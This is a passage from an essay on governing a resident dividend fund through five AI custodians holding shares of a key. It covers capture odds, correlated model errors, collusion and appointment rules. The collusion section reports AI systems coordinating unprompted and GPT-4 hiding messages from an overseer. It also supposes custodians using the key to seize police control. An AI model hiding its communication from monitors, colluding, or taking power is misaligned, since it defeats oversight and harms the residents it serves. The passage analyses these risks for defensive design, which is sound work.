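Unforgeable signatures help a lot. If one custodian signs two different reports, the others will see both as they pass them on. Lamport and colleagues give a method that works with any number of traitors, provided that messages arrive and members notice when one is missing. Later work showed that if messages can be late by an unknown amount, a group needs 3f + 1 members to tolerate f traitors, even with signatures. Founders who expect a government to interfere with the cables should probably plan for seven custodians, which is enough to tolerate two traitors.

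The custodians can all agree and still be wrong. Lamport and colleagues point out that their method for reaching agreement only ensures that every member uses the same input, which may be meaningless. If all the custodians read the same forged bank statement, they will agree that the residents got their money. To detect the forgery, they would need separate evidence, such as reports from a random sample of residents.

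### The odds of capture and deadlock

Suppose a hostile government has a 10 percent chance of capturing each of five custodians during its term. If the captures are independent, the chance that it gets at least three is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

or about 0.9 percent, against 10 percent for a single guardian.

If there is also a 5 percent chance that a single cause captures all five, such as a flaw in software they share, the risk rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086, or about 5.8 percent. Adding custodians hardly helps, since even nine with a threshold of five would leave a risk of about 5.1 percent.

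Raising the threshold doesn't help much either, and it creates a different danger. A government that only wants to stop the dividend can do so without moving the money, by capturing enough custodians that the rest can't reach the threshold. Shamir warned that giving every member a veto "can paralyze the activities of the group". The table leaves out the common cause, which would add about 5 percentage points to most of the figures.

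| Custodians who must agree | Chance that the government can move the money | Chance that it can block every payment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

With a threshold of five, the dividend would be four times as easy to stop as with a single guardian. Breakdowns and power cuts would make deadlock even more likely.

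The founders could use different thresholds for different actions. Any two custodians might release the monthly payment, while moving the fund's capital or changing the list of residents would require four. If software limits the monthly payment to $833 for each person on the list, two captured custodians can do little harm by releasing it. The disadvantage is an 8 percent chance that the government can block changes to the list, which would leave newborn children without a dividend.

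### Whether AI systems fail independently

The 5 percent chance of a common cause was an assumption. Research on how often AI models make the same mistakes suggests the real figure could be higher, at least for errors of judgment.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models from different developers make more similar mistakes as they become more capable.

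The pattern holds for recent models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time. Two independent judges that each erred on 8 percent of questions would both err on about 0.6 percent. These judges erred together on roughly 5 percent, 7.7 times as often as independence would predict.

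Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses such overlap as a number of independent votes. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Kohli tested nine models from seven families and found a ρ of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Five of these models would be worth about two independent judges, and no number of them would be worth more than 2.6. Kohli counted any departure from the majority view of 100 people as an error, and some of the questions divided the people too, so a few of the shared "errors" may have been reasonable answers.

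A test on Colombian law is closer to a guardian's work. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 percent of the questions right, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. On 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the majority often outvoted it.

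*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an even higher correlation, 0.77, between the forecasting errors of three older models. This is weaker evidence, because Spiro measured all the errors against the same yes-or-no outcomes, which would make even unrelated forecasters' errors look similar.

With these correlations, the five custodians in the example would protect against forgeries little better than one would. Suppose the government forges evidence that June's payment arrived, and each custodian has a 10 percent chance of believing it. Under a standard statistical model (the beta-binomial), the chance that at least three believe it is about 7 percent with Kohli's correlation of 0.39, and about 9 percent with the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured for their three leading models.

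Test questions are an imperfect guide to this risk because nobody wrote them to deceive these particular models, while a hostile government would look for forgeries that fooled all five. But checking whether $833 arrived is much easier than interpreting Colombian law, so each custodian's chance of error might be much less than 10 percent. Even if the models share errors of judgment, running them in different countries can protect them well from a police raid.

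More varied custodians would help. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of smaller open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the number of effectively independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the three leading models from different companies. The founders might accept this small loss of accuracy. They could also make one custodian a human committee or a simple program that only counts bank transfers. People are easier to bribe than software, but the same forged file probably wouldn't fool both.

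Voting among AI systems works much better against random faults than against shared ones. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that if the systems' goals drift in effectively random directions, many systems with slightly different backgrounds could judge a decision separately and follow the majority. But if a flaw in their training pushes them all the same way, the majority will drift too.

### Collusion

Custodians might also work together against the residents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems and notes that it may occur even if nobody intended it. After German petrol stations widely adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by 28 percent in markets with two competing stations, apparently because the algorithms had learned not to undercut each other.

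Monitoring the custodians' messages may not be enough to prevent them from coordinating. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4, by now an old model, hid messages in ordinary text and got them past an equally capable overseer 26 percent of the time. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported that supposedly isolated agents coordinated with each other in an incident in July 2026.

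Very similar systems may be able to coordinate without exchanging messages. Each of five copies could act on the expectation that the others will probably choose as it does. If all five concluded that the dividend would be safer if they controlled the police, any three could use the key to pay for an attempt to take control without having discussed it.

The founders can't forbid communication, because the custodians need to exchange reports to agree on what happened. A reasonable compromise is to allow only short signed messages in a fixed form, such as "June: short" or "June: complete". These leave the custodians little room to plan in secret, though the timing of the messages could still carry some information.

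### Dividing assets, functions and locations

The founders also have to decide what to divide.

| Division | Threat it answers | Threat it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| By asset, with each custodian alone in charge of a fifth of the fund | One capture that loses everything | Capture of any one share |
| By function, with separate custodians for holding, judging and paying | A custodian that invents a breach and profits from it | Capture of any one custodian, which stops the system |
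| By host country | A raid, war or court order in one place | A forgery or software flaw that works everywhere |

If five custodians each controlled $300bn of the $1.5tn abroad, losing one would reduce the dividend by $12bn a year, or $1,200 per resident. The other four could keep paying without anyone's consent, so there would be no deadlock. But the chance of losing at least one share would be 41 percent, and the average loss would still be 10 percent of the fund. A threshold of three would reduce the average loss to 0.9 percent, but any loss would be of the whole fund.

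Dividing by function does the most to prevent misuse, because the custodian that judges breaches couldn't cause a breach without help from the custodian that pays. However, with one custodian for each of the three functions, the government has a 27 percent chance of capturing at least one and stopping the system. Giving each function its own group of five, with a threshold of three, would cut this to 2.5 percent if captures were independent.

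They almost certainly wouldn't be, since that takes 15 custodians. Hammond and colleagues note that only a few well-funded developers can build the most advanced models, and that their training data overlap heavily. Five custodians in five different countries might still use the same company's model and the same make of chip.

### Who appoints and replaces the custodians

A threshold of three offers little protection if one person can replace three custodians. If the government fills one of the five seats each year, its appointees will hold a majority in three years without it capturing any sitting custodian. If custodians serve ten-year terms and one seat opens every two years, a government could fill only two seats in its own four-year term. Two seats are enough to block payments under a threshold of four, but not to move the money under a threshold of three.

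If the custodians chose their own successors, the government could not appoint any, but neither could the residents, and a group that had gone wrong would choose others like itself. It would be safer to have five separate bodies appoint one custodian each. These bodies might include an assembly of residents, a foreign central bank and an international organisation. Each could dismiss only its own custodian, so a government would have to win over three of the five bodies.

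The founders also need a way to remove a custodian if the government has captured the body that appoints it. They could let the other four expel it by unanimous vote, but then a second captured custodian could protect the first by voting no. If three votes were enough, three captured custodians could expel the honest ones, though those three could already move the money without expelling anyone.

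Replacing custodians also creates a technical problem, because former custodians may keep their pieces of the key. Shamir shows how to issue new pieces of the same key by drawing a new curve with the same height at x = 0. Old and new pieces can't be combined, so a thief can't recover the key by stealing one piece before the change and two after it. But three former custodians with pieces from the same old curve could still recover the key. After enough replacements, the founders' successors would have to move the fund to a new key, and a majority of the current custodians would have to cooperate.

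Hobbes allowed the sovereign to be an assembly as well as one person, so he would call five AI custodians a single sovereign if together they had the final say over everything, even if they disagreed with each other and five independent bodies had appointed them. Splitting the task doesn't reduce the group's power when enough of its members agree. It makes misuse less likely only if some members would refuse to take part, and five copies of one model would probably all make the same choice.

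Before handing over the key, the founders could test whether the custodians make the same mistakes by sending each custodian the same forged orders separately and recording which orders it accepts. Hossain and colleagues recommend a similar test for AI judges, using a small set of questions with trusted answers to find the mistakes the judges share. If the same forgeries fool all five custodians, the founders should plan as though they had a single guardian.
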